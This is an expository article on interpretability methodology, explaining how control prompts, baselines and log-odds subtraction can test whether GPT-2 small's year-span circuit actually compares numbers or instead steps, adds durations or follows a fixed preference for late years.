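# Control prompts and baselines for claims that a language model's circuit performs a comparison

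## Why a correct comparison does not show that a model compares

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's output by identifying which internal parts act on a given input, what each contributes, and how the contributions combine. Many of its findings take the form "this part of the model computes X". In a well-known example, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model favours two-digit numbers above 32, and they concluded that a small part of it computes the greater-than relation.

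But a model can also produce later years without comparing, and one way of doing so does not use the 32. The claim therefore needs a baseline, a measure of what the model or the method of analysis would produce if no comparison took place.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, or a group of digits. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", while a common year such as 1700 is a single token. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

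GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. At each position in the text it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token there. Twelve layers then add to it in turn. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so a head at the end of the sentence can retrieve the "32" from several words back. The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and the logits are computed from the sum of everything these components have added.

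A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. They look for it by changing activations inside the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. If the behaviour gets worse, the component mattered. Path patching is more selective because it replaces activations only along chosen connections. For example, a researcher can alter what one MLP sends directly to the logits while the next layer still receives the original signal, so any change in the answer comes from the direct connection. Researchers usually test a finished circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.

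### The year-span task

Hanna and colleagues built their sentences from one template, "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". They used 120 nouns that can have a duration ("war", "voyage", "marriage"), centuries from 11 to 17, and start years YY from 02 to 98, so that every sentence has at least one right and one wrong answer. Any two digits above YY count as correct. They scored the model in two ways:

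- Probability difference is the total probability of the years above YY minus the total probability of the years at or below YY.
- Cutoff sharpness is the probability of year YY+1 minus the probability of year YY−1.

Probability difference runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small scores high on it, and the circuit keeps most of that score when the researchers ablate the rest of the model. Attention heads in the circuit carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and late MLPs raise the logits of later years. In the paper's wording, these MLPs "compute greater-than".

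The task is still used, and models pass it easily. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that three models with about one billion parameters gave the correct top answer on 99.6% of prompts.

### Four ways to a later year

The model may have a fixed preference for large two-digit numbers, giving them high logits whatever the start year. A model that always answers 99 is right on every sentence in the set and gets a probability difference of 1. Hanna and colleagues added cutoff sharpness to catch such constant answers. If the start years run evenly from 02 to 98, nearly all the terms cancel, and the average cutoff sharpness of any fixed distribution is (p98 + p99 − p01 − p02)/97, which cannot exceed about 1%. GPT-2 small's average is roughly six times that limit, so a fixed preference cannot be the whole explanation.

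A general preference for late years may still be part of how GPT-2's circuit works. One of the circuit's most important neurons promotes later years at every start year. The interpretability company Goodfire later re-analysed the task with a substitute network trained to imitate GPT-2's MLPs in more readable units, called features. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an influential feature that promotes years above 60 largely regardless of the start year, so it supports 62 even when the start year is 1790. Goodfire selected its features on a single prompt with the start year 1711, where almost any large number is correct, which may have favoured features of this kind.

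**Adding a duration.** The model may add a typical length of time to any number it has read. Its answers would then exceed YY because durations are positive, without the model comparing them with YY. GPT-2's probabilities fall off 15 to 20 years after YY. Hanna and colleagues attribute this to the durations of wars, dynasties and pilgrimages in the training text, but they did not test that explanation.

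A mechanism that steps to the next number can also favour a whole range of later numbers. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. These heads also have what the paper calls a greater-than bias: they give higher logits to items beyond the successor than to items before it. One such head, head 9.1 of GPT-2 small, is part of the year-span circuit. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) gave it a successor score of 87% on the numerals from 1 to 97. But that paper studied sequences such as "1 2 3", where an MLP seemed to do more of the stepping than the head did, so the score doesn't show what the head does with years.

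The phrase "computes greater-than" suggests that the model tests each candidate against YY. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of good evidence for a comparison. The researchers prompted the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the maximum of two numbers. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two lie along separate directions in a shared plane. MLP neurons then signal which is larger, first within limited ranges and then overall. When the researchers transplanted activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, so the transplant had carried over the information that the first number is larger, not the number 60.

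The year-span sentence has no such pair. Its only other number is the candidate answer, which can take up to a hundred values, so a researcher has to infer the test from how the logits depend on YY.

In their simplest versions, the four mechanisms would score as follows on a sentence that starts in 1732.

| Mechanism | Answers | Needs the start year | Needs a comparison | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
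|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference (always 99) | 99 | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| Adding a duration (1 to 20 years, equally likely) | 33–52 | yes | debatable | 1 | 0.05 |
| Stepping | 33 | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Testing (all larger numbers equally likely) | 33–99 | yes | yes | 1 | 0.015 |

Probability difference does not distinguish a real comparison from stepping or adding a duration. Cutoff sharpness does, but here it is lower for the real comparison than for the other two, so a high value is not evidence of comparing.

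Whether adding a duration counts as comparing depends on the level of description. Hindupur and colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it takes, and the machinery that carries them out. A rule that adds a positive duration to YY produces numbers greater than YY, so it compares if judged by what it computes, but not if judged by its steps, because no intermediate result represents "larger or not". The distinction is less clear if each candidate's logit depends only on its difference from YY and jumps where that difference turns positive, because checking the sign of a difference is a way to compare.

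The distinction between comparing and adding a duration matters in practice because the two predict different behaviour elsewhere. Twelve years added to 1795 gives 1807, so a model that only adds would complete "17" with 07, whereas a model that tests candidates against 95 would stay between 96 and 99. The claim that the model compares also has implications for prices or page numbers, to which no duration applies. Until there is evidence of this kind, adding a duration is best treated as a rival explanation.

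### How much a result counts

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, complain that researchers in the field commonly mistake hypotheses for conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats "a circuit computes a function" as a causal claim and asks which alternative explanations remain compatible with the evidence. A likelihood ratio puts a number on that question. For a result E, it is

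P(E if the model compares) ÷ P(E if it does not),

where the denominator averages over the three rivals, each weighted by its plausibility before the result came in. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A result supports "it compares" only to the extent that it would be less likely under the other three mechanisms, and a ratio near 1 changes nothing, however impressive the result looks.

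Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four mechanisms starts with a probability of 25%. The first result is that the top answer exceeds YY on nearly every prompt. The second is that the preference for larger numbers disappears on "The two lottery tickets had the numbers 1732 and 17", which has the same digits but doesn't require the numbers to be in any order.

| Mechanism | Chance of the first result | Chance of the second result |
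|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Stepping | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Adding a duration | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Fixed preference | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The rival mechanisms give the first result an average probability of 0.72, so its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.72, or about 1.3, and the probability that the model compares rises only from 25% to 31%. Almost all the information comes from the second result, that the preference did not persist on the lottery sentence, where the model had nothing to compare. This result has a ratio of about 6.5 and raises the probability to 74%, assuming the two results are independent within each mechanism. If the preference had persisted, the probability would have fallen to 16%.

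The calculation treats the mechanisms as mutually exclusive, but a model may combine stepping, a bias toward large numbers and candidate testing. The useful question is then how much of the probability difference each mechanism accounts for.

The same rule applies to faithfulness. A circuit that steps can reproduce the model's answers as well as a circuit that compares, so a high score shows where the behaviour arises but little about which mechanism produces it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several circuits that replicated a network's behaviour with zero error, and several different algorithms that aligned perfectly with the same internal activity. When explanations fit equally well, the fit has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so does not favour any of them.

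Errors often show more clearly than correct answers whether a model compares. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that models asked to compare quantities with units of measurement make systematic errors, and that simple linear formulas predict the pattern of errors from the difference between the numbers and the difference in scale between the units. We would not expect this pattern from a model that converted both quantities to one unit and then compared them.

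### Three things called a baseline

Researchers use the word "baseline" for three different things.

A control prompt, such as the lottery sentence, matches the task prompt in stated respects but does not require a comparison. The model's output distribution on the control prompt is its default continuation when there is nothing to compare. Only what the task prompt adds to this default could be an effect of comparing.

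A reference input supplies the activations that replace the originals during ablation or patching. Hanna and colleagues used the same sentence with the start year changed to 01. This replacement tests which difference between the two inputs a component carries. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" changes the answer from Paris to Rome. This shows what differs between the prompts, but not what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Patching likewise misses a preference for large numbers that a component contributes equally after 1701 and after 1732.

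The choice of reference for replacing activations can also change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that replacing activations with zero and replacing them with values from other inputs "disagree completely about the same neurons". In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the first reference was accidentally the same set of sentences with the labels swapped, so a replacement meant to be neutral gave the model the opposite rule. One of the findings reversed after the researchers matched the reference properly.

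A null model is a random circuit, a shuffled labelling or an untrained network that goes through the same analysis. It shows how strong a result the method returns when no relevant mechanism is present. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an apparently substantial effect in Llama-3.2-3B, most of which reappeared when the researchers ran the same procedure on shuffled labels. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes checks against null baselines in its proposed audit list for circuit claims. Such checks guard against finding a circuit where there is none, but they do not help to choose among the four mechanisms, because a circuit that merely steps to the next number would stand out from random circuits just as a comparing one would.

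## What models answer when no comparison is asked for

Hanna and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 year-span sentences, each with a random noun from their list and a random start year. Probability difference averaged 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3 points), and cutoff sharpness averaged 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2 points). The most probable answer was a later year for every sentence. If the model had put all its probability on two-digit numbers, a probability difference of 81.7% would mean about 91% on years above YY and 9% on the rest.

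They also plotted the average distribution for each start year, and the probabilities jump sharply just after YY. In a further test, they cut the final "17" from the sentence so that the model had to supply the century as well, and it still put 89% of its probability on valid continuations. That result is weaker than it looks because a bare "17" counts as valid, so a model can pass by copying the century from earlier in the sentence.

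All of these sentences call for a later year. Estimating how much of the score comes from comparing requires knowing what a model could score without comparing, and what GPT-2 answers when the sentence calls for a smaller number or for no particular number.

### How rules that do not compare would score

Hanna and colleagues did not publish scores for simple answering rules, but the definitions of the two metrics are enough to calculate them. The averages below assume that start years are spread evenly from 02 to 98, and all but the last row are calculated rather than measured.

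| Rule | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly among 00–99 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Guess evenly among 61–99 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Always answer 99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Always answer YY | −1 | 0 |
| Always answer YY+1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1 to 17 years, equally likely | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Choose evenly among all larger numbers | 1 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.82 | 0.06 |

Guessing evenly among all hundred numbers gives an average score of about zero, but the score on a single sentence depends heavily on the start year. After 1741, 58 numbers are above YY and 42 are at or below it, so the score is 0.16. The same guess scores 0.76 after 1711 and −0.98 after 1798. A test set with mostly early start years would therefore give a high score to a model that ignores the start year.

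A fixed preference for late years does far better than an even guess. Always answering 99 gives an average cutoff sharpness slightly above zero, only because 99 is YY+1 when the start year is 98.

A model could match GPT-2's averages on both metrics at once without comparing anything. For example, it could answer 99 with a probability of 77%, answer YY+1 with 5%, and spread the remaining 18% evenly over all hundred numbers. The shape of the plotted distributions is better evidence than either score. It rules this model out, because GPT-2's probabilities are highest in the two decades after YY and are not concentrated at 99.

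Adding a duration is harder to rule out. A model that adds between 1 and 17 years and lets the sum run into the next century would have averages of 0.84 and 0.06, very close to GPT-2's. But the standard deviation of its probability difference would be 0.43, compared with GPT-2's 0.19, because this rule scores 1 on every start year up to 82 and then falls steeply, to −0.88 at 98. GPT-2 therefore does not simply add a duration and ignore the end of the century. It could still be adding durations if it has also learned that "17" must be followed by a number below 100, and neither the averages nor the spread would reveal this.

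Average cutoff sharpness barely separates the duration rule from a real test of each candidate. A model that tests each candidate and gives all larger numbers the same probability has low sharpness on the sentence with 1732, but it averages 0.05 over all start years because late start years leave few larger numbers to share the probability. The duration rule has a sharpness of 0.06 at every start year. Breaking sharpness down by start year would separate the two, because the testing rule's sharpness rises from 0.01 at 1702 to 1 at 1798.

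### Number sequences in random order

Hanna and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 also favours later years where earlier ones would be correct, so they looked for what they call its "default behavior". They wrote sequences of four-digit numbers from a single century, such as "1732, 1785, 1714, 17", choosing the century and the last two digits of each number at random. The numbers were generally in no order, so any two digits could have come next.

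After short sequences, GPT-2 mostly produced numbers larger than the last number in the sequence. The share of smaller numbers rose smoothly with sequence length, reaching 50% by a length of 20.

The short sequences are a better baseline for the year-span task than the long ones, even though the long ones give the even split that a model with no preference would produce. Twenty numbers in disorder are strong evidence that a list is unsorted, so a good predictor of text should stop expecting the next number to be larger. A year-span sentence contains only one earlier year and gives no such evidence. On the short sequences, GPT-2 favours larger numbers although nothing in the text calls for them.

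The experiment does not show why it leans that way. GPT-2 may compare candidates with the last number even when it has no need to, and Hanna and colleagues traced this tendency to the year-span circuit. But a fixed preference for certain numbers could produce the same counts. A model that always answered 80 would exceed a random last number between 02 and 98 in 80% of cases. Telling these explanations apart would require the distribution of answers for each last number, and the paper gives only the overall share. It also says that short sequences "mostly" produced larger numbers but gives no figure, so this default cannot be compared directly with the 81.7%.

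### Prompts that call for a smaller number

Hanna and colleagues also varied the wording while keeping a two-digit answer.

| Prompt | Correct answers | GPT-2's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | above YY | above YY |
| A price range from 17YY dollars to 17… dollars | above YY | above YY |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | above YY | above YY |
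| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | below YY | above YY |
| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | below YY | above YY, less clearly |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | below YY | roughly symmetric around YY |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | 05 | often one more than the last number |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | above YY | YY |

GPT-2 scored a probability difference of at least 69% on the first three prompts. The price range matters most because a price has no duration, so GPT-2 cannot be relying only on what it has learned about the length of wars and voyages. However, price ranges have typical widths, and a model that adds a typical width to 17YY would also pass.

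The two reversed prompts are the most informative. The ordinary year-span sentence requires a later year, which GPT-2 tends to give anyway. "Ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" requires an earlier year, but GPT-2 still gives a later one. A model that identified the relation the sentence requires and applied it would have given an earlier year. The result is equally compatible with a test for larger numbers that runs regardless of the sentence's meaning, with stepping, with adding a duration, and with a fixed preference for late years, so it does not help to choose among them. A high year-span score is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 identified from the sentence that a later year was required.

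Some contexts do override GPT-2's preference. After four falling numbers and a fifth, its answers were spread about evenly above and below the last number. After the list that rises in steps of two, it often gave the next number up (1704 where 1705 was correct). Stepping to the next number would produce exactly this error, whereas a model that treated all larger numbers alike would not be expected to favour it.

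"17YY is smaller than 17" is the only prompt in the set that states a comparison in words, and GPT-2 always answers it by repeating YY. Scoring this answer as a year-span answer would give a probability difference of −1, the lowest possible value.

Copying something from the prompt is a default in other tasks too. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested public checkpoints from throughout the Pythia models' training on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Early in training, the models preferred the name that occurs twice. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the repeated one on only 32% of prompts. When the researchers changed the name that selected attention heads read at its first mention, the heads' support moved to the new name, which shows that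 these heads were copying.

In the year-span task, repeating the start year counts as an error, so a tendency to copy would lower the score and a tendency to count upwards would raise it. GPT-2 could have both tendencies by default, so the 81.7% score may overstate or understate how much comparison contributes.

### Newer models

The year-span sentence does not work well on every newer model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports 100% accuracy for GPT-2 small and 0.0% for Llama-3-8B. Llama 3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. It has presumably never been trained on a two-digit token followed by another two-digit number, and it outputs blank space after the unfinished "17". The 0.0% score results from this tokenization, so it is not evidence about whether the model can compare numbers.

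A model of the same size from the same family does compare when asked directly. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 random prompts of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 98.1% correctly, and the five Qwen and Gemma models each answered at least 99.7% correctly. The researchers preferred this format to the year-span sentence to avoid "induction-like behavior", in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text.

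A yes-or-no question also has a default continuation, since a model may favour one of the two words. But on random pairs of numbers, a model that always says yes is right only about half the time, so an accuracy near 100% rules out a constant answer, whereas a year-span probability difference near 1 does not. The yes-or-no question also differs from the year-span prompt in that it states the comparison instead of implying it. GPT-2's failure on "is smaller than" shows that this difference can change a model's behaviour considerably.

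#### Priors over answers

More capable models also have strong preferences among answers. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B rows of identical letters and asked how many letters each row contained. The model was accurate for many multiples of ten and scored 0% on most other lengths. It never gave most numbers as an answer, although the rows covered all lengths evenly. Two other tasks, decoding a simple cipher and forming acronyms, showed the same preference for common answers.

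The researchers then added the sentence "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 49.2% on counting and from 12.8% to 46.3% on acronyms, but only from 31.9% to 34.5% on the cipher. Since the added sentence contains no information about the right answer, the model must often have been able to produce that answer without it, at least for counting and acronyms, but given a more common one instead.

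They also fine-tuned a single layer, keeping every answer in the test set out of the training set, and reached 72.3% on counting and over 99% on the other two tasks. This is weaker evidence on its own, because fine-tuning can teach a new skill as well as uncover an existing one. To check this, they fine-tuned the model the same way on two tasks whose correct answers are all rare strings, such as the product of two three-digit numbers. Accuracy improved much less on these tasks, as expected if a good part of the earlier gain came from weakening the prior.

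Removing the prior from inside the model proved difficult. Two published methods, which each alter a single direction in the model's activations, reached 9.5% and 19.8% accuracy on counting, and both did worse than the unmodified model on acronyms.

In the counting task, the prior usually pulls the model away from the right answer, so it causes noticeable errors at lengths such as 43. A preference for late years would pull a model towards the right answer on most year-span sentences, so there would be no errors to reveal it.

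#### Irrelevant numbers

An irrelevant number in the prompt can also pull a model's answer toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, measured this effect in base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 100 factual questions with numerical answers, each with nine options, and put a sentence about a slot machine containing a low or high number before each question. For one question, the right answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The control prompt kept the sentence but replaced its number with a string of Xs of the same token length.

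All four models' answers moved towards the anchor on average. The shift was largest in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, whose expected answer fell by 14% of the range of options after a low number and rose by 20% after a high one. In the base Llama model, the shifts were about 4% each way. The effect also depended on the answer options. With nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions, but with two options it did so on only 2%.

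Anchoring may help to explain why GPT-2's answers stay within a couple of decades of the start year, but not why they fall on the later side. Anchoring alone would raise the numbers just below YY as much as those just above, so the probability difference would be close to zero or slightly negative. GPT-2's answers to the falling list fit this pattern, but its answers to the year-span sentence don't, so something else must favour the later side there, whether a comparison or a tendency to count upwards.

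### A prompt without a start year

The simplest control is a sentence such as "The war ended in the year 17", which needs two more digits but contains no year to compare them with. As of October 2026, no published study appears to report how GPT-2 completes this or any similar prompt. Every test by Hanna and colleagues includes at least one earlier number.

The sentence with its start year changed to 1701 is the closest prompt in regular use to one that asks for no comparison. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still uses it as the baseline for the year-span task and describes the change as removing the lower bound, because any two-digit year above 01 is then acceptable. But 1701 is still a start year, so a model that steps to the next number would answer 02, and one that adds up to 17 years would answer between 02 and 18. Neither answer shows what the model would say without a start year.

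Zhang and colleagues measured a prior of this kind in the cipher task. They told Llama 3 to guess the decoded word before it had seen the coded one, kept the rest of the prompt as close to the original as possible, and recorded the logits of the candidate words. Another version, "The war lasted from the year XXXX to the year 17", would use the string of Xs from Owusu and colleagues and preserve the wording of the task. The odd string could, however, disturb GPT-2 in ways unrelated to years.

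Whichever wording is used, GPT-2 gives a single distribution over two-digit numbers, which can be scored against every start year from 02 to 98. If GPT-2 had no preference among the numbers, the average probability difference would be about zero. If it spread its probability evenly over the years after 60, the average would be 0.61, three quarters of the score that Hanna and colleagues measured. The control would show how high a probability difference GPT-2's preferences among the numbers alone can produce. Nobody yet knows whether that is closer to 0 or to 0.6. The control could not show that GPT-2 ignores the start year, because its cutoff sharpness already rules that out.

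## Choosing control prompts and subtracting their effect

A prompt without a start year cannot serve as the only control, because it removes too much of the task at once. Suppose GPT-2 favoured later years after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" but not after "The war ended in the year 17". The difference would be due to the 1732, but GPT-2 could be using it to step to the next number, add a duration, or compare years. Researchers can narrow this down with a series of controls, each of which keeps more of the original task than the last.

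### A ladder of controls

| Control | Example | Holds fixed | Removes | Rival it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No start year | "The war that the king had lost ended in the year 17" | the century and the two-digit answer | any number to start from | a fixed preference for late years |
| Irrelevant number | "The doctor lived at house number 1732 in the year 17" | the digits and their position | any link between the number and the answer | anchoring, and stepping set off by any number |
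| Neutral relation | "The exam asked about the year 1732 and the year 17" | two years in one sentence | the order between them | a habit of following one year with a later one |
| Opposite relation | "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | the war and its two dates | the match between later years and right answers | any preference for later years that ignores the wording |
| Same relation, other words | "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | the need for a later year | the phrase "lasted from … to" | a memorised phrase |

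If a model compares because the sentence requires it, its preference for later years should be weak or absent when the prompt has no start year, an irrelevant number or a neutral relation. The preference should reverse when the relation is reversed and persist when only the wording changes. The reversed and reworded prompts test whether the model responds to the relation or only to a familiar phrase, but they are not control prompts in the strict sense because they still require a comparison.

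Hanna and colleagues tried neutral, opposite and reworded prompts on GPT-2. Nobody appears to have published results for a control prompt containing a house number, which would help test whether any number at all would push the answer upwards.

A control can rule out a rival mechanism only if that mechanism would act on the control. An address has no duration, so a model that adds durations only to things that last would not prefer later years after the house number, and neither would a model that compares only when the prompt calls for it. Separating these two mechanisms requires one sentence with a duration but no order, such as "The long war of 1732 resembled the long war of 17", and another with an order but no duration, such as the price range.

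A prompt that asks for the opposite relation can be used to separate the model's default preference from its response to the wording. Suppose the default preference adds d to the probability difference, and the response to the wording adds r when the sentence requires a later year and subtracts r when it requires an earlier one. The task prompt then scores d + r and the reversed prompt scores d − r, so r is half the difference between the two scores. With invented scores of 0.80 and 0.60, r would be 0.10 and d would be 0.70. A small r means that the wording hardly affects the answer. The model may still be comparing the years, but if so, it does this regardless of which relation the sentence requires.

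### Matching the control to the task

If each word is a single token, as common English words usually are in GPT-2, the year-span, house-number and exam sentences each have 12 tokens, and 32 is the eighth. The exam sentence differs from the year-span sentence in only four words.

Position matters because models give more weight to text near the end of the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, put four factual questions with their answers before a new question. The smallest GPT-3 model they used repeated the first two answers about 8 percentage points too often, and the last two 14 and 16 points too often. If the house number were much further from the end than the start year is, it might affect the answer less for that reason alone. After subtracting its effect, we would then wrongly attribute an effect of distance to the comparison.

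Token frequency matters for the answers as well as the prompt. On a task with 14 equally common topics, the same GPT-3 model chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and Zhao and colleagues found that it generally chose topics more often when their names were more common on the web. Some years, such as 1776, are also much more common in text than their neighbours. A control that ends in "the year 17" keeps those frequencies the same, whereas "The train left at 17" would make 30 and 45 more likely.

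The answer format has to match too, or the scores will not be comparable. Suppose that after a control prompt GPT-2 gives only half its probability to two-digit numbers, and divides that half 90 to 10 in favour of later years. The probability difference is 0.40, but the same preference would score 0.80 if all the probability went to two-digit numbers. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, recommend measuring the total probability on the permitted answers, which exposes this problem. Dividing each prompt's probability difference by its total then makes the scores comparable.

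Every answer should also be one token long. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate bias that arises when answers have different numbers of tokens. The control prompt shouldn't contain hints that narrow the possible answers. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 guess a decoded word before seeing the code, they avoided revealing that the answer was an English word.

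A random guess scores very differently after an early start year than after a late one, so a control with a different mix of start years would change the result even if the model behaved identically. It is safest to pair each task sentence with a control that contains the same number.

Matching the original prompt's tokens can conflict with keeping the control prompt natural. "The war lasted to the year 1732 from the year 17" reverses the relation with exactly the same tokens as the original, but hardly anyone writes that way. Hanna and colleagues' version with "ended" and "started" is two tokens longer but much more natural. A result that holds on both prompts is stronger evidence than a result on only one, because the prompts have different flaws.

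### Two ways to subtract

The simplest method takes the difference between two scores:

D = probability difference on the task − probability difference on the control.

A researcher calculates D for each start year and then averages the values. The average is easy to read, but it does not show which years gained.

The second method compares the two prompts answer by answer. For each two-digit year y,

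R(y) = log [p(y | task) ÷ p(y | control)].

R(y) is zero when y is equally likely after both prompts, and positive when the task made y more likely. Because a model's probabilities are the softmax of its logits, R(y) equals the change in the logit of y plus a constant that is the same for every answer.

When the control has no start year, the shape of R, the log ratio of each year's probability under the test prompt to its probability under the control, helps distinguish what the model is doing. A fixed preference for certain years appears in both prompts and cancels, leaving R near zero everywhere. If the model steps to the next year, R peaks at YY+1. If it adds a duration to the start year, R is raised over a stretch that ends after a couple of decades. If it only removes the years up to YY from its default distribution, the probability of every later year is multiplied by the same factor,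 which is one divided by the total default probability of those later years. For example, if the default gave 40% to the years after 60, the factor for a start year of 1760 would be 2.5, and R would be flat at 0.92 (log 2.5) from 61 to 99.

GPT-2's probabilities fall off 15 to 20 years after the start year, wherever the start year lies. No single default distribution has a slope that moves with YY, so something besides ruling out earlier years must favour years closer to the start year. If the slope comes from anchoring, it should also appear after the house number, and dividing by the house-number control would remove it. If it comes from the durations of wars, it should remain after the division.

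Ratios become unreliable when the control probability is tiny. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% produces the same R as a rise from 1% to 10%, although it hardly affects the answer. One remedy is to add up the probabilities on each side of YY first and work with the log-odds of a later year:

L = log [P(above YY) ÷ P(at or below YY)].

#### An invented example

Suppose GPT-2 had the following scores and gave all its probability to two-digit numbers. The probability of a later year would then be (1 + d)/2, where d is the probability difference.

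| Prompt | Probability difference | Probability of a later year | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| House number | 0.55 | 0.775 | 1.24 |
| Year-span | 0.80 | 0.900 | 2.20 |

The probability difference rises by 0.75 from the prompt with no number to the full task. Adding a number accounts for 0.50 of this rise, and the year-span sentence accounts for the other 0.25, or 33%. In log-odds, the rise is 2.10, and the year-span sentence accounts for 0.96 of it, or 46%.

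The shares differ because probability cannot exceed 100%. The probability of a wrong answer falls from 22.5% on the house-number prompt to 10% on the task prompt. This cuts errors by more than half but raises the probability of a correct answer by only 12.5 percentage points.

One reason to prefer log-odds for a claim about a circuit is that a component that adds the same amount to the logits of all later years raises L by exactly that amount, whatever the other components contribute. Its effect on the probability difference, however, depends on the score before the component's effect is added. In this example, an increase of 0.96 in L raises the score by 0.25 if it is added after the effect of the number, but by 0.44 (from 0.05 to 0.49) if it is added first. The component's share is therefore 33% or 58% on the probability scale, depending on the order, but 46% in log-odds in either order.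 Real components do not raise the logits of all later years equally, so this argument is only approximate for GPT-2, and a paper that reports such a share should give it on both scales.

The example uses average scores to keep the arithmetic short. With real data, a researcher should calculate the log-odds for each sentence and then average them, because averaging the scores first gives a different result when scores vary as much as GPT-2's do.

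We can't be sure the 0.25 comes from the comparison, because it also includes the effect of any other computation that the words "lasted from" trigger, such as adding a duration.

### What answer calibration has taught

Researchers have also used both kinds of subtraction on a more practical problem, language models' tendency to favour some answers whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues found that changing the order of four example film reviews in a prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy at classifying new reviews from 54% to 93%. To measure the bias, they replaced the new review with "N/A". An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive".

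Their correction, contextual calibration, divides the probability of each answer by its probability after "N/A" and picks the largest result. With that prompt, a review that received 60% for "Positive" would count as negative, because 60/61.8 is smaller than 40/38.2. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the "N/A" probability. Subtraction worked better when the model could answer with any word, and division worked better when it chose from a list.

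Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) arrived at the per-answer ratio in *Surface Form Competition* while working on a different problem. A model asked what a person should use to be submerged in water may give most of its probability to "bathtub" when the only correct option listed is "whirlpool bath". They divided each option's probability after the full question by its probability after a short, generic ending of the prompt alone. For "The bar closed because", the control was "because". For the year-span task, it would be "to the year 17". They chose an ending from the task because their estimates of an answer's probability "vary wildly" without that context.

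Dividing did not always help. In the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions (OpenBookQA) from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on another (ARC Easy) from 73.5% to 63.3%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, a smaller GPT-3 model scored 58.5% when given the passage and question and 62.2% when given only the generic ending. Without that control, readers might have taken the 58.5% as evidence of a weak ability to answer the questions.

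Later methods have mostly changed the control. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) writes several of them as the same fraction with different denominators. The denominator is the model's output after "N/A", after random words from the same subject area, or averaged over a batch of real questions. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that when there are only two answers, each method amounts to a threshold on the log-odds, and the control sets that threshold.

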